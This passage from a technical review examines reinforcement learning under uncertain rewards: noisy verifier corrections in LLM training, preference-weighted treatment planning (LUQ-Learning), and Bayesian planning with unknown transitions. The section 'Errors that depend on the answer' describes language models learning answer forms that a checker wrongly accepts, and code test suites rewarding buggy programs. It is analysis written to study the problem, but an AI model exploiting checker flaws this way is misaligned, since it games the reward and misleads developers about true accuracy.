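*Checking the Checkers* explains that subtracting the group's average already removes the offset caused by false positives. This leaves the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. With constant error rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO therefore only enlarges the updates by a factor of 1/J, without changing their direction.

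It is less clear whether the size of J matters. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise only slows learning if J is positive, while wrong answers take over if J is negative. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise also lowers the accuracy that training eventually reaches. The results probably differ because their analysis includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so the penalty holds the model back more. By their formula, a model that starts at 30% accuracy, with a checker that errs 20% of the time in each direction, would level off at 59% if the penalty had a weight of 1. With a weight of 0.1, it would exceed 99%.

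### How much the corrections helped

El Mansouri and colleagues used reward models as checkers. They estimated the checkers' error rates on a fifth of the training data, where they knew the correct answers and altered half of them to create wrong ones. The table shows accuracy after training with Dr. GRPO.

| Task | Language model | Reward model | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
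|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Maths | Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Maths | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 22% | 32% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Maths | Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 2% | 39% | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Code | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Code | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53% | 23% | 8.6% | 8.7% |

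The correction helped in every row of the table, but some of the gains may be chance. In a separate test with ordinary GRPO, they applied the surrogate without adjusting the standard deviation, and accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They conclude that a partial correction does harm. But this correction cancels in their own algebra, so the two runs should have had the same updates. The 3.7-point gap therefore probably reflects random variation between runs, and it is larger than four of the six gains in the table.

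In simulations with artificial errors, the corrected Llama model beat the same model trained on true rewards, 71.0% to 65.7%. Larger updates might explain this, but removing the effect of the errors cannot. A fairer comparison would also weaken the penalty in the uncorrected runs.

The error rates also have to be accurate. Under El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, estimating J to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 correct and 2,400 wrong answers when J is 0.6, and about 22,000 of each when J is 0.2. Even with that many answers, the estimate may be off, because the altered answers may not fool the reward model as often as the language model's own mistakes do.

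Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending a random share of the rejected answers to a second checker. If the first checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the second overturns 12 of the 60 rejections it reviews, they infer 120 false negatives. The estimated rate is 120/520, or 23%, assuming that the accepted answers are all correct. They divide the number of overturned rejections by the probability of review, which is the same weighting that Lee and Kosorok use for clinic tests.

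Their "forward" correction needs only this rate, b. It multiplies an accepted answer's effect on the model by b and a rejected answer's by b − 1, so with b = 0.2 the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. It raised average accuracy on six sets of maths problems by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points in four models, compared with training on the rule-based checker alone.

These gains probably don't come from correcting errors. The weights are the checker's report minus a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. When they instead used the successful appeals to correct the rewards directly, three of the four models did worse than with the rule-based checker alone. The forward correction also drops GRPO's usual comparison within each group of answers, which may explain part of the improvement.

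They also tried deliberately wrong error rates. The backward correction worked well when the assumed rates were too low but got worse when they were too high, because overestimating the rates shrinks the denominator and amplifies the noise. The forward correction was less sensitive to wrong rates.

### Errors that depend on the answer

All these corrections assume that the checker's errors are random given whether the answer is correct. But a language model can learn to write the kind of answer that the checker misjudges. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct answers, 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 60% of wrong answers with a certain opening phrase. On a problem that the model solves 10% of the time, an attempt without the phrase earns 0.10 on average, while a wrong answer with the phrase earns 0.60. If the phrase was rare when the developers measured the error rates, the surrogate reward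 for such an answer would average 0.74, although its true reward is 0. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how strongly the checker's errors are related to features of the answer that training can change.

They tested one such case, in which the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in the usual format but 45% of those in other formats. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. They take this as evidence that the corrections are robust. But correct answers in unusual formats earned a reward 55% of the time, compared with 20% for wrong answers, so the checker's errors don't explain why uncorrected training made the model worse.

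*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied the pattern of errors on a simple task. Depending on the pattern, training slowed, levelled off early or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted the outcome.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined real code test suites that sometimes accept faulty programs. In a preregistered study, training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed, which is what the theory predicts when J is positive. But nearly half of the reward given to wrong programs went to ones with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that developers could have identified beforehand. Developers could repair the tests for those tasks, whereas correcting the reward with one pair of average error rates would leave the weak tests in place.

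## Treatment plans for patients whose priorities are unknown

A doctor treating chronic back pain has no single right answer to check a treatment plan against, because two patients can end up with the same pain and fatigue and value the result differently. One would gladly accept fatigue for a day without pain, while the other would rather have the pain and a clear head. Their rewards depend on priorities that the doctor can learn only by asking, and patients will answer only a limited number of questions.

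Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating patient preferences into estimation of optimal individualized treatment rules*, use a questionnaire to tailor a single treatment decision to each patient. Their method relies on item response theory, best known for its use in scoring exams. It treats a patient's answers as noisy evidence of how much one outcome matters to them compared with another, just as exam answers are noisy evidence of a candidate's ability. It then recommends a treatment using the resulting posterior over the patient's priorities.

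*A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning* (Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok, 2023) extends this to several decisions and any number of outcomes, using a method called Latent Utility Q-Learning, or LUQ-Learning. A later version, with Yating Zou as a fourth author, adds policies that account for uncertainty about the patient.

The method was designed with the Biomarkers for Evaluating Spine Treatments (BEST) study in mind, a trial for chronic low back pain that expects at least 600 patients. Each patient first gets one of four treatments at random: a form of psychotherapy, the drug duloxetine, supported self-care, or exercise with manual therapy. After twelve weeks, patients who have responded well continue as before, and the others add a second treatment or switch to a new one, again at random. Because the treatments are assigned at random, inverse reinforcement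 learning can't infer patients' preferences from them. Patients instead answer twelve either-or questions about outcomes, rank the outcomes by importance, and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7.

LUQ-Learning treats a patient's satisfaction rating as evidence about her priorities, alongside her other answers, rather than maximising the rating itself, which is a coarse measure. Suppose a patient reports being satisfied whenever the result is worth more than 5 to her. One treatment always gives her 5.5. Another gives her 9 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise, an average of 8.5. Maximising the rating would favour the first treatment, which always satisfies her, even though the second is worth far more to her on average.

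### Hidden weights and visible outcomes

Each outcome has a score Y, scaled so that higher is better. Each patient has a hidden weight w for each outcome, and the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The patient's utility, which is the latent reward, is

U = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + …, with one term per outcome.

To choose a treatment A for a patient with history H, the doctor needs the average of U given both. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance. For outcome j this gives

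E[wⱼYⱼ | H, A] = E[wⱼ | H, A] × E[Yⱼ | H, A] + Cov(wⱼ, Yⱼ | H, A).

Zitovsky and colleagues follow Butler and colleagues in assuming that, once the history is known, a patient's weights are independent of both the treatment and the outcomes. The covariance is then zero, and the treatment says nothing about the weights, so

E[U | H, A] = sum over outcomes of E[wⱼ | H] × E[Yⱼ | H, A].

This splits the problem in two. The questionnaires supply the average weights, and any regression method can predict the outcomes. The doctor needs only the mean of the posterior over weights because utility is linear in them, just as a policy's value is linear in the reward. (The product also meets the iterated-expectation condition for a surrogate reward, since its average is right for every history and treatment.)

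Random assignment makes the treatment independent of patients' weights, but the outcomes can still depend on them. Suppose half of the patients with a given history put a weight of 0.8 on physical function and 0.2 on pain relief, and the other half do the reverse. In an exercise programme, the first group trains harder and reaches a function score of 8, while the second reaches 4. Both score 5 for pain relief. The average weights are 0.5 and the average function score is 6, so the product formula gives the programme 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5. Its true average utility is 6.1, because the patients with the higher function score also give function more weight. The difference of 0.6 is the covariance between the weight on function and the function score. A doctor who used the formula would wrongly prefer a drug that scores 5.8 on both outcomes, and a larger trial would not correct the mistake.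 Asking patients better questions could correct it, because the covariance comes only from differences between patients that their histories don't reveal.

LUQ-Learning also gives each patient one set of weights for the whole plan. A newer method, *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)* (2026), lets preferences change from one stage to the next. It extends the yes-or-no questions of Butler and colleagues to questions with several possible answers, so each question reveals more. According to the paper, no earlier method is known to combine several stages, several treatments and patient preferences, but LUQ-Learning does.

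### Working backward through two treatments

The Q-learning described earlier updates a table of values after every step. A trial with a fixed number of stages allows a simpler version, which starts from the last decision and works back. For two stages, LUQ-Learning proceeds as follows:

1. Use the answers of all patients to fit a model of how weights lead to answers.
2. For each patient, compute the average weights given everything known before the second treatment.
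3. Fit a regression that predicts each outcome from that history and the second treatment.
4. Multiply the average weights by the predicted outcomes and add up the products. This gives Q₂, the value of each possible second treatment, and the plan picks the highest.
5. Record that highest value for each patient, and fit a second regression that predicts it from the first treatment and what was known before it. This gives Q₁, and the plan picks the first treatment with the highest Q₁.

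In step 2, Zitovsky and colleagues draw 2,000 sets of weights from the population distribution and average them, giving more influence to sets that make the patient's answers more probable. The satisfaction rating at the end of the trial helps fit the model in step 1, but it can't be used in step 2 because it comes after the decision.

Step 5 doesn't multiply average weights by average outcomes, because that can undervalue treatments that leave later choices open. Suppose that before the first treatment a patient's weight on pain relief is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, with the rest on function, and that a later questionnaire will reveal which. The doctor can then choose between second treatments that score 8 for pain relief and 2 for function, or 2 and 8. In either case, the matching treatment is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. Before the questionnaire, however, the average weights are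 0.5 and the average scores are 5, which gives a value of only 5. This calculation omits the covariances between weights and scores, which add up to 2.4 because the doctor chooses the second treatment after learning the weights. A doctor who relied on it at the first stage would choose a treatment with a sure value of 6 over keeping both options open, which is worth 7.4.

The maximum in step 4 also introduces the optimizer's curse, though its effect fades as the estimates improve. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that as the errors in the average weights, the predicted outcomes and the predicted later values all shrink, the value of the plan approaches the best a doctor could achieve knowing the patient's answers but not the patient's weights.

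### Why the most probable weight picks the wrong treatment

An invented example with one patient shows why step 2 uses the average weight. The log-odds of her weight on pain relief, log(w/(1 − w)), have a normal posterior with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The most probable log-odds are 2, which corresponds to a weight of 0.88. The average weight is only 0.78, because the weight can fall far below 0.88 but can't rise far above it.

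She can take a drug that scores 7 for pain relief and 2 for function, or have physiotherapy, which scores 6 and 7. The drug is better if her weight on pain relief is above 5/6 (about 0.83), which lies between the two estimates.

| Weight on pain relief | Drug | Physiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (at the most probable log-odds) | 6.40 | 6.12 |
| 0.78 (average) | 5.88 | 6.22 |

A doctor who uses 0.88 as the patient's weight prescribes the drug, which is worse than physiotherapy by 0.35 on average. The drug is better with probability 0.58, but then only by 0.67 on average, whereas physiotherapy is better by 1.74 on average in the remaining cases. The example of the van on the mountain road has the same problem. Using the median weight doesn't change the choice, because it is also 0.88. The most probable value on the scale of the weight itself is 0.997, which favours the drug even more.

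More answers could change the decision even if the most probable log-odds stayed the same. If they cut the standard deviation below about 1.2, the average weight would rise above 0.83 and the drug would be the right choice.

The advantage of physiotherapy depends on the rule that the weights add up to 1. If the weight on function were instead fixed at 1 and the weight on pain relief were the odds w/(1 − w), the drug would be much the better choice, because the odds average 54.6. Both versions of the utility lead to the same choice when the patient's priorities are known, but they differ in how much that choice matters under each possible set of priorities, as with rewards learned from rankings. By making the weights add up to 1, Zitovsky and colleagues assume that a point of pain relief is worth as much to someone who cares only about pain as a point of function is to someone who cares only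 about function. They also advise putting the outcomes on comparable scales, since recording pain out of 100 and function out of 10 would change the meaning of every weight.

### What more patients can and can't reveal

LUQ-Learning does use a MAP estimate, but for a different unknown. The model in step 1 has parameters θ that are the same for everyone, such as how strongly each question separates patients who care about pain from those who don't. The method picks the θ that maximises

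log p(θ) + sum over patients of log P(patient's answers | θ),

where p(θ) is the prior density and the probability of a patient's answers is an average over all the weights that the patient might have. The maximisation therefore never settles on a value for anybody's weights.

Using a single estimate of θ does little harm because every patient adds evidence about the same parameters, while the prior's contribution stays fixed. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the estimate converges to the true θ and its error becomes approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. With many patients, the posterior of θ is narrow and nearly symmetric, so its peak and mean almost coincide.

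Each new patient adds new unknown weights. The model for the BEST study has 88 parameters regardless of the number of patients, but it also has two hidden quantities per patient, which makes 9,600 for 4,800 patients. Only a patient's own answers give direct information about that patient's weights. In another simulation, each patient answers ten yes-or-no questions. A rough calculation suggests that a patient with middling answers could still put anywhere from 30% to 70% of the weight on the first outcome, and that range covers only one standard deviation on either side. Recruiting a thousand more patients would hardly narrow it.

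Butler and colleagues prove that their rule approaches the one a doctor would follow if they knew each patient's preferences, provided that the numbers of patients and questions both grow without limit. With a questionnaire of fixed length, LUQ-Learning can at best approach the plan that is optimal for a doctor who remains unsure of the patient's preferences.

With few patients, θ is uncertain too, and a fully Bayesian method would average over it. Zitovsky and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with different priors for θ. If the value of the plan changes a lot, the data contain too little information about θ, and the remedy is a simpler model or more questions.

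### Simulated patients with back pain

All the tests of LUQ-Learning use simulated patients. The main test imitates the BEST study and has three outcomes scored from 0 to 10. The second treatment doesn't affect the first outcome, and a treatment that improves one of the other two outcomes worsens the other. The table shows how much each plan raised average utility compared with random treatment, with the standard deviation over 400 runs in brackets. All the plans use random forests, which average many decision trees, for their regressions.

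| Patients | True weights known | LUQ-Learning | Equal weights | Final satisfaction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.169 (0.15) | 0.155 (0.14) | 0.148 (0.14) | 0.076 (0.15) |
| 600 | 0.190 (0.13) | 0.177 (0.13) | 0.171 (0.12) | 0.116 (0.14) |
| 1,200 | 0.202 (0.12) | 0.189 (0.12) | 0.180 (0.12) | 0.153 (0.15) |
| 2,400 | 0.225 (0.13) | 0.213 (0.12) | 0.203 (0.12) | 0.203 (0.16) |
| 4,800 | 0.303 (0.11) | 0.288 (0.11) | 0.277 (0.11) | 0.341 (0.18) |

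LUQ-Learning beats equal weights at every size, but only by 0.006 to 0.011 on a ten-point scale. Even perfect knowledge of the weights adds no more than 0.026.

With 4,800 patients, the plan that maximises the final satisfaction rating overtakes LUQ-Learning by 0.053, or about five standard errors if the runs of the two plans are treated as independent. It also beats the plan that knows the true weights. This is possible because knowing the weights doesn't remove the need to estimate the outcomes, so that plan's performance isn't an upper limit. But Zitovsky and colleagues don't explain why a plan with less information should do better.

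The figures for equal weights are harder to reconcile with the published design. The first outcome averages 5 under every treatment. The averages of the other two always add up to 10, because one gains what the other loses. The average of all three is therefore 5 whatever the doctor does, so a plan that maximises it should do about as well as random treatment. Yet its reported gain is between 0.148 and 0.277. The simulation probably differs from its description, so its small margins are weak evidence of the benefit of learning what patients want.

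A second simulation removes the conflict between outcomes and varies the number of stages. Patients answer two yes-or-no questions at every stage and rate their satisfaction after each treatment. The standard deviations over 400 runs are between 0.25 and 0.32.

| Patients | Stages | True weights known | LUQ-Learning | Equal weights | Final satisfaction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 | 1.253 | 1.166 | 1.147 | 0.673 |
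| 600 | 8 | 1.302 | 1.253 | 1.207 | 0.506 |
| 2,400 | 2 | 1.312 | 1.207 | 1.176 | 0.893 |
| 2,400 | 8 | 1.366 | 1.281 | 1.215 | 0.719 |

In the two-stage plan, increasing the number of patients from 600 to 2,400 didn't bring LUQ-Learning closer to the plan that knows the weights. The gap went from 0.087 to 0.105. With 600 patients, going from two stages to eight cut the gap to 0.049. Zitovsky and colleagues attribute this improvement to better estimates of θ, but a more direct explanation is that each patient answers more questions about the same weights. With 2,400 patients, going from two stages to eight cut the gap less, from 0.105 to 0.085, and the gap was slightly wider at four stages than at two.

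Zitovsky and colleagues also repeated the first simulation with a wrong assumption about how weights vary in the population. With 4,800 patients, the error in the estimated average weights was about thirteen times as large as under the correct assumption. Increasing the sample from 300 to 4,800 patients reduced the error by only 7%, compared with 72% under the correct assumption. Even so, LUQ-Learning gained 0.451, against 0.440 for equal weights and 0.483 for known weights. As with the operator who misjudged the repair cost, a large error in the estimate caused only a small loss. Real patients' weights won't follow any assumed distribution exactly, so the researchers suggest comparing several models on held-out patients and checking whether the chosen model can reproduce the pattern of real answers.

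### The comparison with Butler's method

The clearest gain over equal weights comes from a simulation modelled on a schizophrenia trial. It has one decision, two kinds of antipsychotic, and two conflicting outcomes, efficacy and side effects. Butler and colleagues used the same setting, so the comparison could include their method.

| Plan | 100 patients | 200 | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
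| True weights known | 3.24 (1.06) | 3.83 (0.80) | 4.13 (0.48) | 4.32 (0.26) |
| LUQ-Learning | 2.81 (1.16) | 3.27 (0.84) | 3.47 (0.59) | 3.64 (0.46) |
| Equal weights | 2.81 (1.06) | 3.02 (0.77) | 3.04 (0.48) | 3.07 (0.26) |
| Final satisfaction only | 1.80 (1.36) | 2.19 (1.02) | 2.44 (0.63) | 2.63 (0.34) |
| Butler's method | 2.07 (1.45) | 2.37 (1.32) | 2.37 (1.36) | 2.28 (1.52) |

LUQ-Learning ties with equal weights at 100 patients and leads by 0.57 at 1,500. Butler's method does worse than equal weights at every sample size and barely improves with more patients.

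In this setting, according to Zitovsky and colleagues, Butler's method is the same as LUQ-Learning except that it leaves out the final satisfaction rating and fits the parameters by expectation-maximisation. The two plans therefore summarise a patient's posterior in the same way and differ only in their data and fitting procedure, so comparing them doesn't provide evidence about modes and means.

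The missing rating probably explains most of the difference. If the model reversed every patient's hidden trait and the direction of every question, the yes-or-no answers would be just as probable, but the weights on efficacy and side effects would be swapped. The answers alone can't distinguish these two versions, but the satisfaction rating can, because patients tend to be more satisfied when the outcome they care about has gone well.

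The reported errors fit this explanation. The average error in the weights for Butler's method was 0.214 with 100 patients and still 0.196 with 1,500, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A run that ended at the mirror image would have an error of roughly 0.4. If half of the runs ended there and the rest were nearly correct, the average and the standard deviation would both be about 0.2, however many patients took part. The melon shopper's swapped varieties created a similar ambiguity. Knowing the direction of a single question in advance would remove the ambiguity here, so these errors are a poor guide to how Butler's method would perform with a questionnaire whose questions have a known meaning. They also show a limit of the MAP estimate for θ, since data from more patients can't show which of two equally high peaks is correct.

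None of these simulations compares a plan based on each patient's most probable weights with one based on the average weights. A fair test would keep the fitted θ and the predicted outcomes the same and change only the summary of each patient's posterior. Until someone runs that test, the case for the average rests on the linearity argument.

### Policies for the majority and for the worst case

The later version of the work offers two alternatives to planning with average weights. It proves bounds on how much they can lose but doesn't simulate either.

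The modal policy draws many sets of weights from the patient's posterior, finds the best treatment for each, and picks the treatment that is best most often. For the patient in the earlier example, it picks the drug, which is best with probability 0.58. Plugging in the most probable weights is a different method, but it also picks the drug for her. If many patients gave the same answers and all received the drug, it would suit 58% of them better, but the other 42% would lose so much that the group as a whole would be worse off.

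The bound on the loss uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount. If a treatment is worse than the best one on average but still has a probability α of being better for the patient, the difference between their utilities must vary a good deal. For a single decision, this gives

average loss ≤ √((1 − α)/α) × standard deviation of the difference.

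For the drug and physiotherapy, the standard deviation is 1.49, so the bound is 1.28, while the actual loss is 0.35. The formula guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 only if the drug is better with probability at least 0.90. The modal policy therefore fails this test, although its actual loss is within the limit.

Zitovsky and colleagues recommend average weights when uncertainty about the patient is small, and the modal policy when it is large and the aim is to suit as many patients as possible. But all the policies choose the same treatment if the uncertainty is small enough, so the choice between them matters when it is large. Average weights still give the highest average utility then. A doctor therefore needs a separate reason to suit as many patients as possible instead of maximizing their total utility.

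The robust policy picks the treatment with the highest worst-case utility over all weights within δ standard deviations of the average. With two outcomes, and if no weight in that range is negative, this amounts to subtracting δ standard deviations from each treatment's average utility.

Suppose physiotherapy is unavailable, and the alternative to the drug scores 5.5 on both outcomes, so it is worth 5.5 whatever the patient's weights. The drug's value averages 5.88, with a standard deviation of 1.24. With δ = 1, the drug's worst case is 4.63, so the robust policy picks the alternative and gives up 0.38 on average. It makes the same choice for any δ above 0.30.

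The published proof first bounds the loss by δ times the standard deviation of the treatment that the robust policy chooses. That bound is zero in this example, but the loss is 0.38. The error comes from a reversed sign in the proof. The correct bound uses the standard deviation of the treatment with the highest average utility, which gives 1.24. A looser bound in the same result still holds because it allows for the largest possible outcomes under any treatment. But it is so loose that guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 here would require a δ of 0.18 or less, and the policy would choose the drug anyway with a δ that small.

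To get bounds for plans with several stages, Zitovsky and colleagues add up the losses from each decision. Their proof multiplies average weights by average outcomes at every stage. This is generally valid only at the last stage, because later treatments depend on what patients reveal. The bounds are therefore more reliable for a single decision than for a plan.

The robust policy also protects only against uncertainty that the model includes. If the model is wrong about how questionnaire answers relate to the patient's priorities, the true weights may lie outside the range the policy considers, and the patient may then fare worse than in the policy's worst case.

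## When the dynamics are unknown or the agent can still learn

The same proof justifies planning with a patient's average weights or a machine's average repair cost. It assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities and settles on a plan before any more evidence arrives. Planning with averages can fail when either assumption is false.

### Averaging the transitions

Suppose a market stall earns 1 per day while its permit lasts. The permit is either permanent or temporary, with equal probability, and the owner doesn't know which. A temporary permit lapses each night with probability one half. The discount factor is 0.9.

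If the permit survives each night with probability p, the stall is worth 1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 10 with a permanent permit and 1.82 with a temporary one. The average of these two values is 5.91. At the average p of 0.75, the stall would be worth only 3.08, so an owner who planned with that probability would sell it for 4 and lose 1.91 on average.

The calculation goes wrong because the same unknown applies every night. The stall has a 50% chance of being open after ten nights, since a permanent permit certainly survives and a temporary one almost never does. With a survival probability of 0.75 each night, the chance would be only 6%. The average probability would give the right value if a new coin toss decided the type of permit every night. (If the stall lost 1 per day instead, the same mistake would understate the loss.)

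The error also disappears if the process never returns to a state. If the stall moved to a new town each day, and each town had its own independent permit, each unknown probability would enter the calculation only once. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator and its Relation to LSTD, TD and MC* (Grünewälder and Obermayer, 2009) finds that sampling bias also depends on whether the process has cycles. When it does, value estimates that satisfy the Bellman equation can be unbiased in every state only in special cases.

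The planner can still use the posterior mean reward when transitions are uncertain, if the rewards and transitions are independent under the posterior. The average value of a policy is then its average visit counts multiplied by the mean rewards. For the stall, the average number of discounted visits is 5.91. But in general no single table of transitions reproduces the average visit counts of every policy, so the planner can't find the best policy by solving one ordinary decision problem, as it could when only the reward was uncertain.

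### A second-order correction

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derive an approximate correction for a fixed policy. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give its Bayesian form as

E[V] ≈ V̂ + γ²X̂Q̂V̂ + γB̂.

Here V̂ is the vector of values under the average transitions P̂, and X̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ contains the expected discounted visits under those transitions. Q̂ accounts for errors in the transitions, and B̂ accounts for errors that affect both transitions and rewards.

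The correction comes from writing the true transitions as P̂ plus an error and expanding the value as a series in that error. The first-order term averages zero, because P̂ is the posterior mean. The second-order term contains the error twice, so it doesn't average zero. It matters when the process leaves a state according to a wrong probability, comes back, and leaves according to the same wrong probability again. The entry of Q̂ for states i and j measures this as

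Q̂(i, j) = sum over states k of Cov(P(i, j), P(i, k)) × X̂(k, i),

where P(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j, and X̂(k, i) is the expected number of discounted visits to i from k. If the process can't return to i, the entry is zero. The formula assumes that errors in the transitions out of different states are independent.

For the stall, X̂ and V̂ are both 3.08 and the variance of p is 0.0625, so Q̂ is 0.0625 × 3.08 = 0.19. The correction is 0.81 × 3.08 × 0.19 × 3.08 = 1.47, which raises the estimate from 3.08 to 4.55. This closes about half of the gap to the average value of 5.91, because the higher-order terms it omits are large when p could be 0.5 or 1. If p could instead be 0.65 or 0.85, the average value would be 3.33 and the corrected estimate would be 3.31.

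### When one unknown affects both reward and transitions

B̂ is always zero in the version of the formula that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, so the formula multiplies the reward by the sum of the errors in the transition probabilities. That sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1.

In the original paper the reward can also depend on the next state, in which case B̂ matters. Suppose a customer buys from a catalogue with probability p, which is again equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. A purchase earns the seller 1 and keeps her as a customer. Otherwise the seller earns nothing and loses her for good. Her value averages 5.45. Multiplying the average visits, 5.91, by the average reward, 0.75, gives 4.43, which is too low because she makes more visits when each visit earns more. Using the average p throughout gives 2.31.

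The term for this correlation should be γX̂B̂, not γB̂, because an error in one state's reward affects every state that leads to it. The main text of the 2007 paper includes X̂, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues omit it, as do Mannor and colleagues in their online appendix. The customer's corrected value is 3.59 without X̂ and 3.95 with it, which matches a direct second-order expansion of her value.

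The sampling version of the correction uses almost the same formula but moves the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the true p for the stall is 0.75, and estimates of it come out as 0.5 or 1 equally often. The estimated values then average 5.91, while the true value is 3.08, so an analyst who wanted a sampling-unbiased estimate would correct downwards. A planner who knows only that p is 0.5 or 1 has to correct upwards from 3.08, the value at p = 0.75.

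### The catalogue experiment

Mannor and colleagues tested the sampling version on the records of a mail-order clothing company with 1.72 million customers. At each mailing date, the company decides whether to send a customer a catalogue, which costs about 65 cents. The researchers sorted customers into 64 states by how recently and how often they had bought and how expensive their purchases were. They split the 164 million observations into 250 samples and estimated the value of the company's existing policy from each sample, with a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period.

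The estimates averaged $28.65 per customer, compared with $28.54 from the full data, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their standard deviation was $0.97, so random error in a single sample mattered far more than bias. The table uses 100 larger samples to show how bias and standard deviation, as percentages of the value from the full data, depend on the discount factor.

| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
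|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.12% | 0.42% | 0.99% | 2.38% |
| Standard deviation | 3.57% | 3.33% | 3.88% | 5.26% |

The bias grows as the discount factor approaches 1, because an error in a transition probability then affects more future steps. It shrinks faster than the standard deviation as the sample size n grows, in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n. In an earlier version of the work, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), Mannor, Simester and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias is not useful because the random error is usually much larger.

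That conclusion suits a company with about 1,400 observations per possible transition. It doesn't help the stall owner, who has no observations and would sell for too little. But the second-order formula is also least accurate when data are scarce. For a small problem, the owner could instead draw many transition tables from the posterior, calculate the policy's value under each, and average the results.

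Grünewälder and Obermayer point out another limit. Mannor and colleagues treat the number of visits to each state as fixed, which makes the estimated transition probabilities unbiased. If the number of visits is random, those estimates can be too low on average, and the errors can cancel to give unbiased values.

Choosing a policy from the data caused a much larger bias than valuing the existing policy. Mannor and colleagues used 1% of the data to find the best mailing policy and the rest to value it. The estimate from the 1% sample was too high by roughly $2.12, or about 6.3% of the best achievable value of $33.59. For the existing policy, the bias with samples of the same size was only about $0.12. This is the optimizer's curse again, and valuing the policy on separate data is the same remedy double Q-learning uses.

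### What trying an option can reveal

The owner of the market stall could also open a second one. It would either earn 1 or lose 1.2 every day, with equal probability, and the first day would show which. The mean reward is −0.1 per day, so a planner who uses it keeps the second stall closed, for a value of 0. But the owner could open it for one day and close it if it lost money. That plan is worth

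½ × 10 + ½ × (−1.2) = 4.4.

The value of information is how much better a planner expects to do by using evidence that a plan will produce. Here it is 4.4, but the mean-reward planner never gets any of it. A closed stall provides no evidence, so the planner has the same reason to keep it closed every day.

Trying the stall is worthwhile if it has more than an 11% chance of earning money, whereas planning with the mean reward requires a chance above 55%. Similarly, if the van's operator could see the first bill and then switch, trying the mountain road would be worth about 2.7 more than always taking the detour. A planner using the most probable cost would then be right to send the van over the road, but only for the first trip.

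### Beliefs as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive problem takes later evidence into account by making the planner's belief part of the state. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, write its Bellman equation as

Q(s, b, a) = R_b(s, a) + γ × sum over s′ of P_b(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, b′).

Here b is the current posterior, R_b and P_b are the mean reward and mean transition probabilities under it, and b′ is the posterior after the next observation. V is the highest Q-value in the new state under b′. If the reward is also informative, as with the second stall, the planner averages over the possible rewards too.

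This equation still uses the posterior mean reward and the mean transitions, and both are correct for one step. The earlier mistakes came from using the same means for every later step. If the first stall's permit survives a night, the probability that it is permanent rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the stall is then worth 7.27 on average. Its value the day before was therefore 1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 7.27 = 5.91, which is the correct average. The Bellman equation gives 3.08 only if the owner learns nothing from the permit's survival.

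Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a convenient form of the problem for unknown transitions, due to Duff (2002). The belief is a set of counts of how often each action in each state has led to each next state, including starting counts that represent the prior. The mean probability of a transition is its share of the counts for that state and action, and each new transition adds one to its own count. They call a physical state together with these counts a hyper-state.

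A policy that solves this problem is Bayes-optimal. It does no better on average than someone who knows the true model, because it may have to use some steps to gather information. A Bayes-optimal owner may never discover that an option is good. If the second stall had only a 5% chance of earning money, the owner would be right not to try it.

The difficulty is the number of possible futures. With |S| states, t steps can produce |S|ᵗ different histories even for a fixed sequence of actions. Five states and ten steps give almost 10 million. Sorg and colleagues note that an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never return to the same belief, so storing the values of beliefs it has already considered helps little.

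Ghavamzadeh and colleagues review several ways to approximate the solution. In the method of Strens (2000), the agent draws one model from the posterior, solves it, and acts on the solution for a while before drawing another. If the stall owner drew a new model every day, they would open the second stall with probability one half each day until they had tried it. This strategy is worth 4.0, slightly less than the 4.4 from trying the second stall immediately.

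Dearden and colleagues (1999) instead add a value of perfect information to each action's expected value. This bonus is the average improvement from learning the action's true value and then choosing again. For the second stall, the bonus is ½ × 10 = 5. Committing to the stall forever is worth −1, so the stall's score is −1 + 5 = 4 and the owner opens it. The method evaluates one discovery at a time, so it can undervalue a first step that is useful only with later ones.

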